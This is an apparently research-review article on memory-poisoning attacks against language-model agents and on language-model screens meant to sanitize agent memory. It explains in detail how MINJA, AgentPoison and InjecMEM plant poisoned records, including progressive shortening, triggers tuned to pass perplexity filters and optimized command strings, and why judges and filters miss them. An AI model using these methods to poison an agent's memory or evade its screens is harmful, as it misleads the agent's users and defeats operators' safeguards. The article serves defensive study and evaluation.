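# Language-model sanitization of agent memory: what the tests against memory-injection attacks found

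## How an agent's memory is poisoned, and where a language model can screen it

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model plans a task, calls tools such as a database or a web search, and acts on what they return. The model works from its prompt, the text the program gives it, and keeps nothing from one session to the next. Developers therefore attach a long-term memory, a store outside the model that holds facts about the user, notes on past tasks or whole worked examples, which the agent can look up in later sessions.

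Because the agent relies on this store, an attacker who gets a false or malicious record into it can change what the agent does in later sessions without taking part in them. Researchers call this memory injection or memory poisoning, and a stored record that serves the attacker's aim is a poisoned record. One proposed defense, called sanitization, uses a language model to block, clean or rewrite suspect content before it can do harm. A model that only decides whether to accept or block content is a language-model judge.

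### The path of a record

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's memory into three parts: a persistent store, a write function that turns the current context into a memory update, and a retrieval function that maps a query to some of the stored entries. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of these parts as a loop of retrieve, interact and write. At the start of a session, the system looks up records relevant to the new request and places them before it. The agent then does the task, and at the end the system writes something about the session into the store. Some agents save the question and their full reasoning, while other memory systems extract short facts, merge them with older ones or link them into a graph.

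Retrieval mostly works by similarity. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system also converts the new request and picks the *k* records whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity with it. For vectors *u* and *v*, cosine similarity is *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The number *k* is small. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked three agents that retrieved three, four and five records per query. Similarity captures topic and wording, but as Bhowmik (2026) points out in *The Price of Safety*, it doesn't check whether a record can be trusted.

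Dong and colleagues also give a clinical example. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital patients by writing database code, and each of its memory records contains a past question, the reasoning and the code. Suppose one record has an ordinary question about patient A, but its reasoning starts with the statement that patient A's data is under patient B and continues with a lookup of B.

- **Write.** The agent worked through the question and saved the run. In the experiments EHRAgent saved every run, because no user was there to say whether an answer was right.
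- **Store.** The record sits among honest ones, and nothing marks it as different.
- **Retrieve.** Days later somebody asks for patient A's prescriptions. The new question resembles the stored one and names the same patient, so the record lands in the top four.
- **Use.** The system puts the four records into the prompt as worked examples, followed by the new question. The model imitates its examples, repeats the remark about patient B and returns B's prescriptions.

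Each component worked as its designers intended. The remark is also plausible, since a hospital that had merged two duplicate files could hold a true record with the same wording. A judge cannot tell from the text alone whether the remark is true and would have to query the database.

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, extend the life cycle to six phases by adding the sharing of records and their deletion or rollback. A poisoned record can also lead the agent to write new ones. Yang and colleagues call this propagation and distinguish it from persistence, where retrieval keeps returning the original record. For example, EHRAgent would save the run in which it gave B's prescriptions for A, creating a second poisoned record from an honest user's question. This record would remain even if the original were deleted.

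### Routes into the store

The most powerful attacker writes directly to the memory store. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assume partial access to the agent's database, enough to insert a few records. They argue that this is realistic where a third party hosts the memory or the agent draws on a publicly editable source such as Wikipedia. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls attacker models of this type impractical because they require access to the store or to the user's credentials. Records inserted this way can bypass the agent's own write step, so a check placed there may miss them.

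An attacker can poison an agent's memory with ordinary queries if many users share that memory. In MINJA, the attack of Dong and colleagues, the attacker is another user, who asks about patient A and adds text that leads the agent to produce the redirection to B in its own reasoning. The attacker then repeats this with less and less added text. By the end the questions look normal, but the agent still produces the redirection because it is imitating the poisoned records it saved earlier. If each user has a separate store, the attack fails unless the attacker can pass for the victim, which Dong and colleagues consider feasible through account hijacking. Dash and colleagues do not study shared stores.

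A third way to poison an agent's memory is to write something the agent will read. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, study an attacker who controls only a document, web page, email or code repository that a user asks an assistant to process. Text inside it leads the system to save a fabricated memory about the user. The attacker has no access to the model's weights, the system prompt, the memory store or the later conversation. *MemoryDojo* includes a similarly limited attack, in which the attacker appends text to a single tool result and ordinary tasks follow. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much*, one earlier web-based attack had to get the same text stored hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

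What triggers the write matters as well. Dash and colleagues list four triggers:

- an explicit instruction in the content to remember something;
- a standing policy in the system prompt to keep relevant information;
- automatic summarization, for example when the context window fills up;
- the conversion of a finished task into a reusable procedure.

Only the explicit instruction has to look like a command. Under the other three, the agent may save a statement because it seems useful, so a false statement that contains no instruction can also poison its memory.

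### Where a model can screen, and what it can do there

A language model can examine the material at several points along this path, and it has different information at each one, as the clinical example shows.

| Point of screening | What the model reads | The clinical example at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming query or document | The user's question, or the whole document, before the agent works on it | Suspicious added text in the attacker's early questions, nothing unusual in the last ones |
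| Candidate record (write-time screening) | The material about to enter the store | The question together with the reasoning that redirects A to B |
| Retrieved record (read-time screening) | The stored text, with or without the new question | The same redirection, if the memory system has kept it intact |

Screening incoming questions can still defeat MINJA even though its last questions look clean, because those questions work only if the earlier, cruder ones left records in the agent's memory.

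Bhowmik compared a judge on the write path with one on the read path, both running on the same model. The write-path judge received a whole conversational turn with its speaker, while the read-path judge received a short extracted string, without the turn it came from or the user's question. A write-path judge also rules on each turn only once, while a read-path judge rules on a memory every time retrieval returns it. In the experiment, this came to 2,250 write-path verdicts and 7,650 read-path verdicts. Repeated judging gives more chances to catch a poisoned record and more chances to withhold a good one. Read-time screening also covers records that predate the defense. Bhowmik names one further point for screening, just before the agent acts on a memory, where a check can compare the record with the action it is about to cause.

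The design of the memory system limits where a screen can go. In some products the assistant writes memories itself through a tool. In others a separate memory manager reads the conversation and decides what to keep. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that if the manager runs afterwards, the assistant has already taken in the adversarial content. A defense can also screen at more than one point. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a screen that gives each candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1, stores only those with a high score, and filters again at retrieval.

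The simplest action is to accept or reject. Bhowmik's write-path judge labels each turn "suspicious" or "benign" and blocks or admits it accordingly. Rejecting a turn also discards any legitimate content in it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a scanner that avoids this by trying to locate the planted text in a document and remove only that, leaving the rest for the assistant. This could easily be insufficient for the clinical record. If the sentence about patient B is removed, the remaining steps still answer a question about patient A by looking up B, and the model can copy those steps.

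Rewriting goes further by having a model restate the content, for instance as plain facts without commands. This helps against text that relies on commands, but a faithful rewrite would preserve a statement such as "Patient A's data is under patient B", which contains none. Many memory systems already rewrite what they store for reasons unrelated to security, so Yang and colleagues have their evaluation model look for poison that survives word for word, in transformed form, or in fragments.

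### What the percentages count

The detection rate, also called recall or true positive rate, is the share of poisoned items that the screen flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it flags. Neither rate gives the share of blocked records that were actually poisoned. If ten of 10,000 candidate records are poisoned, a judge with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% blocks nine poisoned records and about a hundred legitimate ones. This problem is hard to see in test sets because they tend to contain similar numbers of poisoned and legitimate items (3,240 and 2,997 in the benchmark of Dash and colleagues).

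Bhowmik's false quarantine rate divides wrongful blocks by decisions, and a read-path judge makes one decision for each retrieved memory. The share of questions affected can therefore be higher than the rate. If an agent retrieves ten memories per question and the judge wrongly drops each with a probability of 2%, independently, about 18% of questions lose at least one memory. Utility, meaning how well the agent does its ordinary tasks, shows whether these losses matter. Bhowmik measures it as the difference in accuracy on the same questions with and without the defense, when no attack is under way. Dong and colleagues report a utility drop, which compares accuracy on unrelated queries with and without poisoned records in memory.

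The remaining rates describe the attack. Broadly, the injection success rate is the share of attempts that put a poisoned record into memory, and the attack success rate is the share of later victim queries on which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Some papers define these rates differently, which changes the results. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), for example, counts an attack as successful only if the agent behaved safely with clean memory and took the attacker's action with poisoned memory. This excludes mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

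| Work | Name of the rate | What counts as a success | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Injection success rate | The agent produces the attacker's reasoning steps | All attack queries |
| Dong and colleagues | Attack success rate | The response contains those steps | Later queries that name the victim |
| Dash and colleagues | Attack success rate | The store contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase | All test cases |
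| Dash and colleagues | Retrieval success rate | A later response reflects the instruction | Cases in which the write succeeded |
| Chen and colleagues | Attack success rate for retrieval | Every record that retrieval returns is a poisoned one | Test queries |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Adversarial usage rate | The planted memory affects behavior | Sessions with that memory in the prompt |
| Yang and colleagues | Behavioral reach | The attacker's objective occurs in at least one later session | Runs of many sessions |

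What Dash and colleagues call attack success is what most others would call injection success. Behavioral reach can be much higher than the per-query rate. For example, if the attack works once in each of ten runs, and each run has twenty later tasks, the reach is 100% but the attack succeeds on only 5% of tasks. Yang and colleagues report both figures for this reason.

Success rates that count only cases where the poison was retrieved also overstate how often an attack works overall. An attack through a document must get a memory saved, have it retrieved, and have it influence the agent, so its end-to-end success rate is roughly the injection rate times the retrieval rate times the usage rate. Pulipaka and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, against planted memories aimed at the agent's actions. The attack got such a memory saved in only 6.5% of attempts, retrieval then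 returned it 94% of the time, and these memories influenced 60% of the related sessions in which they reached the prompt. Together, these rates give an end-to-end success rate of a little under 4%. Lin and colleagues cite an attack on a different memory system that succeeds in 76.6% of cases once retrieval has returned the poison, but in 35.6% overall. They warn that success rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

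A detection rate alone doesn't determine how often an attack succeeds. In a hypothetical case, an attacker plants ten records about each of ten patients, and a judge catches 90 of the 100. Clinicians then ask five questions about each patient, and without the judge all 50 answers would have been wrong. The detection rate is 90% and, if every attempt would otherwise have produced a record, the injection success rate is 10%, but the attack success rate depends on which ten records passed.

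| The ten records that pass | Wrong answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsily worded, unlike any real question, so retrieval never returns them | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| All about the same patient | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| One about each patient, worded like real questions | 50 of 50 | 100% |

The bottom row assumes that one poisoned record among the few in the prompt is enough to mislead the model. Some evidence for this comes from retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from retrieved documents. In the tests of *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), one injected passage alone reproduced most of the successful attacks. *MEMSAD* (2026) supports the top row. It reports that in a store of 1,000 records, the legitimate ones diluted two attacks by factors of 4.6 and 7.1 because neither attack used a trigger phrase to force retrieval.

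A real attacker will try to end up in the bottom row. An adaptive attack is adjusted to the particular defense it faces. Pulipaka and colleagues, for example, let their attack generator work with the defended prompt format. A detection rate measured on attacks written before the defense existed is therefore weak evidence of which records will pass once attackers know the defense.

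## What the attack papers tested: MINJA and AgentPoison

The MINJA and AgentPoison papers, which introduced the best-known memory-injection attacks, also contain tests of screening. These tests were meant to show that the attacks survive, so the input each screen received matters as much as its score.

### How MINJA gets the agent to write the poison

MINJA's attacker can only ask questions, so the agent has to write the poisoned record itself. Normally it wouldn't, because a question about the victim term (patient A) gives it no reason to bring up the target term (patient B). *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces "bridging steps" to connect them, which are remarks at the start of the agent's reasoning that redirect any question about the victim term to the target term.

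The attacker gets the agent to produce them by adding text to an ordinary question and then removing it bit by bit, which Dong and colleagues call progressive shortening. The added text, or indication prompt, gives a plausible reason for the switch. Progressive shortening works because each shortened question is almost identical to the one before it, so retrieval returns the run that the agent has just saved. After four or five cuts, only the ordinary question remains, copied unchanged from the test data.

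Some agents, including the shopping agent in these experiments, save a run only if the user is satisfied with the result. That rule doesn't stop MINJA, because the attacker is the user who judges the result.

Dong and colleagues attacked three agents. EHRAgent answered questions about two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. RAP shopped in Webshop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products. The third, which they built themselves, answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. For each data set they chose nine pairs of victim and target. For each pair they mixed 15 attack questions with 50 ordinary ones, then asked 30 new questions about the victim. For the exam agent, they used 10 attack questions, 30 ordinary ones and 10 new ones.

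| Agent and its model | Data set | What the attacker swaps | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | MIMIC-III | One patient for another | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | eICU | One drug for another | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, GPT-4 | Webshop | One product for another | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, GPT-4o | Webshop | One product for another | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam agent, GPT-4 | MMLU | The right answer for a wrong letter | 100% | 68.9% |
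| Exam agent, GPT-4o | MMLU | The right answer for a wrong letter | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages in the paper's introduction, 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for attack success, are the means of these six rows, apart from rounding. Injection success hardly varies, but attack success ranges from 30% for one exam term to 100% for several products. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap between the two rates to retrieval. During injection, each of the attacker's questions closely resembles the one before it, so the agent nearly always retrieves the malicious records. A victim's later question can be worded quite differently. On the exam questions, an average of only 1.8 of the five retrieved records were malicious. On MIMIC-III, the attack also weakens as legitimate records accumulate in the store.

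Records from different attackers also compete for the same few places. When a second attacker attacked the clinical agent after a first, the second attacker's success rate fell from 50% to 30% for one pair of patients and from 86.7% to 70% for one pair of drugs.

More capable models did not protect the agents in these tests. The attack succeeded more often on the shopping agent with GPT-4o than with GPT-4, and an exam agent running on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. Dong and colleagues also tried Llama-2-7B, a small open model, but it scored below random guessing on the exam questions, so testing the attack on it would have shown little.

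The gradual shortening contributed less than its prominence in the method suggests. On three pairs of drugs, removing it lowered injection success from 93.3% to 75.6%, but attack success only from 87.8% to 82.2%.

### An assertion, then a test

The first version of the MINJA paper, from March 2025, has one paragraph on defenses. Dong and colleagues assert that the attack bypasses moderation systems such as Llama Guard, a Meta language model that labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. They reason that the indication prompt and the agent's resulting steps look plausible and harmless. They add that sanitizing the memory would not help either, because the stored records are hard to detect for the same reason. The paragraph gives no detection rate, and its only illustration is a t-SNE plot, which draws the vectors of the stored records as points on a plane.

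The Llama Guard claim is probably true, but passing that filter is weak evidence that an attack would get past a judge whose prompt asks about manipulation. Meta trained Llama Guard to recognize categories of harmful content such as violence, and a remark about where a hospital keeps a patient's data belongs to none of them. The plot is relevant to a different defense, which looks for outliers among the vectors and will struggle if poisoned and legitimate records overlap there. A language model that reads the words has information that the plot leaves out.

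The later version, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, omits the claim about Llama Guard. Dong and colleagues instead used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as a judge with two prompts, one written for the clinical agent and one general. They counted how many attack questions each prompt flagged, and how many of 50 legitimate questions per data set the general prompt flagged by mistake.

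| Data set | Attacks flagged, clinical prompt | Attacks flagged, general prompt | Legitimate questions flagged, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (patients) | 131 of 135 (97%) | 123 of 135 (91%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| eICU (drugs) | 130 of 135 (96%) | 121 of 135 (90%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Webshop (products) | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 (39%) | 0 of 50 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 (32%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |

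Dong and colleagues conclude that a targeted prompt fails to generalize and that a general one raises too many false alarms. The table supports this only in part. On MIMIC-III the general prompt did raise far too many false alarms, with the judge flagging two thirds of the legitimate questions. On eICU the same prompt caught nine in ten attacks and wrongly flagged only three in fifty legitimate questions, which many operators would accept as a starting point. Both tests used the same agent, judge and subject matter, so the difference must come from the questions or the cover story. On the shopping and exam questions, the general prompt instead missed most of the attacks.

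The clinical prompt was written for hospital questions, so it unsurprisingly missed a fraud about toothbrushes. A shop would write its own prompt, and Dong and colleagues did not test one. The zeros do show that a hospital's prompt cannot simply be moved to another agent. There is a more serious doubt about the 97%, because if the writer of the clinical prompt knew how the attack was worded, an operator who has never seen the attack should expect a lower figure.

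With only 50 legitimate questions per data set, the false positive rates are also rough. Zero false positives in 50 questions is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. The section on screening without an attack covers how rates of this size would affect a busy agent.

### What the judge read, and what the counts leave open

GPT-4o read only the user's question, not the agent's reasoning or the record the agent then stored. In the previous section's terms, it screened incoming queries. The later paper does not test a judge that screens records at write time or read time, so it leaves the first version's claim about sanitizing memory untested.

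Dong and colleagues also do not state which version of each attack question the judge read. Each question went through five or six rounds, from the full indication prompt down to the clean question, but the totals of 135 and 90 equal the number of attack questions, so each received one verdict. The judge can hardly have read the final version, which is an unaltered question from the data set. It flagged 90% of the attack questions on eICU but 6% of the legitimate ones, so it must have seen some of the added text.

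The later rounds work only if the earlier ones left records, so a judge that read every round would get several chances to catch each attack, and its detection rate per attack could be well above the rate in the table. But if the judge saw the full indication prompt and still passed 82 of the 135 shopping attacks, it would probably also pass the shorter, less suspicious versions.

Dong and colleagues did not run the attack with the judge in place, so the experiment does not show how often victims would still have received wrong answers. If the operator discarded every question flagged under the clinical prompt, four attack questions about patients would remain. These could concern at most four of the nine victims, leaving at least five unaffected. Under the general prompt, twelve would remain, enough to reach all nine.

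For the shop, the 82 survivors come to about nine per victim. The closest evidence on whether nine would be enough is a separate experiment in which Dong and colleagues varied the number of attack questions on the clinical agent and kept the proportion of ordinary ones roughly constant. Going from 15 attack questions to 10 left attack success about the same on eICU (87.8% and 91.1%) but cut it from 61.1% to 36.7% on MIMIC-III. The effect of removing a third of the attacker's questions can thus range from none to a large drop in success, depending on the data. Because a judge doesn't remove questions at random, but presumably removes the clumsier ones first, the ones it leaves may be as effective as any.

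The records that MINJA stores would give a judge more evidence of the attack than the questions do. In the examples that Dong and colleagues print, the stored question is clean, but the reasoning next to it includes the claim that one patient now goes by another's number, or that a data error requires replacing one drug with another. One shopping record pairs a request for a children's toothbrush with a purchase of floss picks. A judge that compared the two would have a fair chance of noticing the mismatch.

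The exam records are even easier to detect. The attack moves the answer four letters forward in the alphabet, so with options A to D the result always falls between E and H. A one-line program could reject such a record without a language model. The clinical records remain hard to judge because a hospital might really have merged two files, and the text alone isn't enough to tell whether it did.

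Later work nevertheless treats it as settled that plausible records get past inspection. *A-MemGuard* (2025), which proposes a defense, says that auditing memory entries one at a time fails because the dangerous ones look plausible and do harm only in a particular context. It cites Luo and colleagues (2025) for this, not MINJA, so the belief has more than one source. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* introduces MINJA by its injection rate of over 95%. Dong and colleagues measured that rate with no screen in place, and it is well above the share of victims' questions that went wrong.

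### AgentPoison: defenses that act on the query

AgentPoison dates from July 2024, before MINJA, and assumes a more powerful attacker because the attacker can insert records directly. The attack also needs a trigger, a short phrase that must appear in the later question. Each planted record pairs an ordinary question containing the trigger with a malicious solution, such as a sudden stop for a driving agent.

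Chen and colleagues use optimization to find trigger words that move any question containing them far from all ordinary questions in the embedding space and close to other questions with the trigger. The agent then retrieves the planted records when a question contains the trigger, and almost never otherwise. The search uses the weights of the embedding model, but the resulting triggers also worked on models the attacker could not inspect, including one from OpenAI.

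AgentPoison reached 82% retrieval success and 63% end-to-end success on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and EHRAgent. The planted records made up less than 0.1% of the store, and performance on ordinary questions dropped by less than 1%. The average attack success rate of at least 80% given in the abstract corresponds to the retrieval rate, not the end-to-end rate.

The first defense that Chen and colleagues considered is a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *T* tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

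perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) · Σ log *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it) ).

Ordinary prose has low perplexity and random strings have high perplexity, so a filter can reject any question above some threshold. AgentPoison's optimization includes a "coherence loss", which is the perplexity formula without the exponential, computed with a small model such as GPT-2. The attacker keeps this loss below a limit while searching for the trigger, so the attack is designed to satisfy the same measure the filter uses. Chen and colleagues report that the trigger evades perplexity checks.

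The second defense has a language model rephrase the user's question before retrieval, in the hope that the rewording removes the trigger. Chen and colleagues report that their trigger evades this defense as well. If a trigger reads like a natural part of the sentence, the model has no particular reason to drop it, and a paraphrase with a similar vector may still fall in the same region of the embedding space.

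Even a perfect rephraser would not sanitize memory, because it changes only the question. The poisoned records stay in the store, and any question that arrives without rephrasing, perhaps through another tool that shares the store, can still retrieve them. In MINJA, the victim's question contains nothing for the rephraser to remove. It is an ordinary question that names patient A, and a faithful paraphrase has to keep the name, which causes the poisoned record to be retrieved.

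Chen and colleagues also discuss a defense in which the model works through each retrieved record separately and then combines the answers, so that the answers from the other records outweigh the answer from one bad record. They argue that it can hardly stop AgentPoison, because every record the agent retrieves can be a planted one. Their argument holds only if the attacker has planted at least as many records as the agent retrieves. It does not cover the variant with a single planted record, which they present as needing especially little poisoning, unless the agent also retrieves only one.

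### InjecMEM: a small judge at read time

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer attack and tests read-time screening against it. The paper assumes an attacker who sends the agent one message and has no access to the memory store. The message begins with a long "anchor" full of words typical of a topic such as health, so that later questions on the topic retrieve it. The anchor is followed by a "command", a gibberish-looking string of tokens optimized to make the agent's model give a fixed response wherever the string appears in a long prompt. To optimize the command, the attacker needs the weights of that model or a closely related one.

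The main target was MemoryOS, a memory system that stores exchanges with the user verbatim as "pages". The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. After the injection, the first question on the topic retrieved the poisoned page 61.4% of the time. The rate was 35.4% over the first fifty questions, because legitimate conversations kept filling the store. The average of the rates for the first question, the first ten and the first fifty was 46.5%. This explains why Lin and colleagues cite a success rate for this attack of 76.6% after retrieval but 35.6% overall. Plain instructions in place of the tuned string never worked.

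Tian and colleagues then put four screens between retrieval and the prompt. One was a language-model judge, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is from the same family as the agent's model but much smaller. They chose it because it is fast and cheap to run. Two others, ProtectAI and PromptGuard, are small classifiers trained to detect prompt injection, and the fourth was a perplexity filter. To measure the damage to legitimate memory, they ran the same screens on ordinary pages being written to the store and counted the rejections.

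| Screen | Legitimate pages rejected | Poisoned page reaches the prompt | Attack succeeds once the page is in the prompt | Attack succeeds overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.5% | 76.6% | 35.6% |
| Language-model judge | 0.65% | 36.2% | 75.4% | 27.3% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 39.1% | 76.3% | 29.8% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 35.2% | 76.6% | 26.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 71.8% | 0% | none | none |

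The judge stopped a little over a fifth of the poisoned pages that would otherwise have reached the prompt. It did about as well as PromptGuard, a classifier with 86 million parameters. Pages that got past a screen were as effective as before (fourth column), so the screens helped only by removing pages.

The judge did poorly for text that contains a long run of gibberish, probably more because of its own limits than because the task is hard. It had only half a billion parameters and, to save time, read a shortened version of each page. Since the command follows a long anchor, shortening may sometimes have removed the part that showed the page was poisoned. Tian and colleagues used the usual threshold of 0.5 for the judge and both classifiers. They note that a lower threshold would catch more poisoned pages but also reject more legitimate ones. It isn't known how a stronger judge would do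 on the same pages, though testing one would take little effort.

The perplexity filter stopped the attack completely, but it also removed nearly three quarters of the legitimate memory, which would leave an agent with little long-term memory. Tian and colleagues set the threshold at 40 because it was the most permissive setting that let no poison through. The filter also works only because InjecMEM's command is gibberish, and AgentPoison had already limited the perplexity of its trigger two years earlier.

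All of this concerns systems that store the user's words unchanged. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the attack for such systems, and they leave systems that summarize or rewrite exchanges before storing them to future work. A summary probably wouldn't preserve a precisely tuned string of tokens, so rewriting might defeat this attack without a judge. Rewriting would do much less against MINJA, as the clinical example in the previous section showed.

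## A-MemGuard and later defense papers

The clinical record about patient B is hard to judge by itself because its text does not reveal whether the remark is true. *A-MemGuard* addresses this difficulty by comparing each record with others retrieved for the same question. It illustrates the problem with a stored rule to put urgent-looking emails first. The rule is sensible alone, but when a phishing email arrives, it leads the agent to favor the attacker's message. The paper also cites a benchmark, Agent Security Bench, in which language-model detectors missed 66% of poisoned records.

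### How A-MemGuard compares records

When a question arrives, the system retrieves *K* related records, four by default. A language model takes each record separately and writes out the answer it would lead to. It then condenses that reasoning into a path, a chain of entities joined by relations. If *P* is the set of all *K* paths, each path *p*ᵢ gets a divergence score

*s*ᵢ = *S*(*p*ᵢ, *P*),

and the system drops record *i* if *s*ᵢ exceeds a threshold τ. The agent works with the records that remain.

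In the main experiments, the score is a yes-or-no verdict from a language model, which reads all the paths and decides whether each is safe and consistent with the question and the other paths. *A-MemGuard* also tested two numerical scores. The first measured how far a path's vector lay from the average of all the paths, and it failed to keep poisoned records out at any threshold. The second treated paths outside any dense cluster as suspect. Some settings removed all the poisoned records, but at those settings the clinical agent answered only about 40% of ordinary questions correctly.

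The system saves the path of each dropped record in a separate store of "lessons". Before the agent acts, the system looks for lessons that resemble the agent's plan. If it finds any, it adds them to the prompt under a warning not to repeat them, and the agent revises the plan.

### One poisoned record in five, then three

Suppose a clinician asks for patient A's prescriptions and the system retrieves five records. A clean record gives the path "patient A → look up A → A's prescriptions". A poisoned one gives "patient A → filed under B → look up B → B's prescriptions". As a stand-in for the model's judgment, let a path's score be the share of the other four paths that end at a different patient, and let τ be 0.5.

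| Poisoned records among the five | Score of each honest path | Score of each poisoned path | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/4 = 0.25 | 4/4 = 1 | Four honest records |
| Three | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.5 | Three poisoned records |

The comparison works as intended with one poisoned record, but with three it removes the two clean records and leaves the agent with only poisoned ones. The lesson store then also lists the correct lookup of patient A as a mistake to avoid, and that lesson could outlast the poisoned records.

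The same logic can penalize accurate new information. If the hospital did merge the two files yesterday, the one record that reflects the merger disagrees with four older ones. *When Agents Remember Too Much* raises the related objection that memory systems that store plain facts offer no reasoning paths to compare.

A language-model judge can decide that a redirection looks unsafe even when most paths contain it. A-MemGuard's threat model still assumes that poisoned records are a small fraction of the memory. But they may be a larger fraction of the records retrieved, since the attacks aim to have them retrieved.

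### The experiments

*A-MemGuard* tested the defense against AgentPoison on two agents, EHRAgent and one that answers yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA data set. Each ran on GPT-4o-mini and on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with two different retrieval models. A third test repeated MINJA's attack on exam questions. The paper compares A-MemGuard with three simpler screens on the retrieved records:

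- The LLM Auditor, the baseline closest to plain sanitization, has GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-8B act as a security analyst that removes manipulative or incoherent content and keeps the rest.
- The classifier is DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned on safe and harmful prompts. It reads only the first 25 tokens of a record.
- The perplexity filter rejects records whose text is unusually surprising compared with the others.

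The averages below come from the paper's individual results. They cover four combinations of model and retriever for the first two agents and two models for the exam questions.

| Screen | Retrieval success, EHRAgent | End-to-end attack success, EHRAgent | End-to-end attack success, StrategyQA | Attack success, exam questions | Benign accuracy, EHRAgent | Benign accuracy, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
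| None | 100% | 100% | 41.5% | 65.0% | 67.8% | 61.4% |
| LLM Auditor | 44.2% | 93.1% | 37.8% | 58.3% | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 100% | 97.3% | 34.7% | 62.8% | 25.0% | 62.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 98.9% | 38.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| A-MemGuard | 1.6% | 22.9% | 29.6% | 24.4% | 62.4% | 68.6% |

On EHRAgent, the Auditor cut the attack's retrieval success by more than half, but the attack's end-to-end success stayed at 100% in three of the four configurations, so a detection rate is a poor guide to outcomes. The classifier did even worse. It stopped almost none of the attack, and the clinical agent lost most of its accuracy, probably because medical records look nothing like the prompts the classifier was trained on.

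A-MemGuard has the highest benign accuracy of the four screens in every configuration. Compared with no defense, its benign accuracy ranges from 11.7 points lower on EHRAgent to 14.1 points higher on StrategyQA. The Auditor also gained 11 points in one configuration. A screen has no obvious way to improve an agent that is not under attack, so swings of this size are probably mostly noise. Nearly all the EHRAgent percentages are multiples of 1/47, so the test apparently had only 47 questions.

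The paper also tested the defense on a team of cooperating agents exposed to misinformation. A-MemGuard raised task success from 80% to 95%, while the Auditor raised it to 86.7%. On EHRAgent, A-MemGuard used about 7,800 tokens, compared with 3,600 for the undefended agent and about 8,000 for the Auditor.

### Where "over 95%" holds

*A-MemGuard* claims in its abstract to cut attack success by over 95%, and the version at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats the figure. Retrieval success on EHRAgent did fall by 98% to 100% in all four configurations. But the end-to-end attack success rate fell by less than 95% in all eight AgentPoison configurations, with cuts of 64%, 64%, 87% and 94% on EHRAgent and between 11% and 36% on StrategyQA.

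Some of the remaining "attack success" may be ordinary error. On EHRAgent, the end-to-end attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini and one of the retrievers was 36%, even though poison got through retrieval in about one question in 47. A metric that counts every wrong answer as an attack success would produce such a gap and understate what the defense achieved.

The indirect attack's success rate on exam questions fell from 66.7% to 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini and from 63.3% to 23.3% with Llama. These are relative cuts of 62% and 63%, which the paper reports as "more than 60%". Results varied a lot between victim terms, each of which had only ten test questions. With GPT-4o-mini, the number of successful attacks fell from seven to one on questions containing "water", but only from eight to seven on those containing "patient".

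The weaker result is surprising given the paper's argument. In Dong and colleagues' exam test, fewer than two of the five retrieved records were malicious on average, so honest records usually formed the majority that A-MemGuard needs. AgentPoison, by contrast, counts a retrieval as successful only if every returned record is poisoned. If *A-MemGuard* kept that definition, the undefended clinical agent retrieved no honest records, and the defense did best where it had no honest majority. The model's judgment of whether a path fits the question would then explain more of the result than agreement among records does. That would also favor language-model judges, provided that the judge sees the question together with the record.

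Even in the paper's worked example, where the judge reads four records for an exam question and correctly drops the poisoned one, it also drops a legitimate record because that record is not directly relevant to the question.

These results all come from screening memory at read time. A-MemGuard needs the user's question to build its paths, and it filters what the agent reads without deleting anything from the store. A judge that screens writes would have only a single candidate record and no future question, so these results don't measure its detection rate. Each round of MINJA builds on earlier records, so read-time screening can also prevent some poisoned writes. The exam result combines that effect with the filtering of records for victims' questions.

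### Other groups' tests of A-MemGuard

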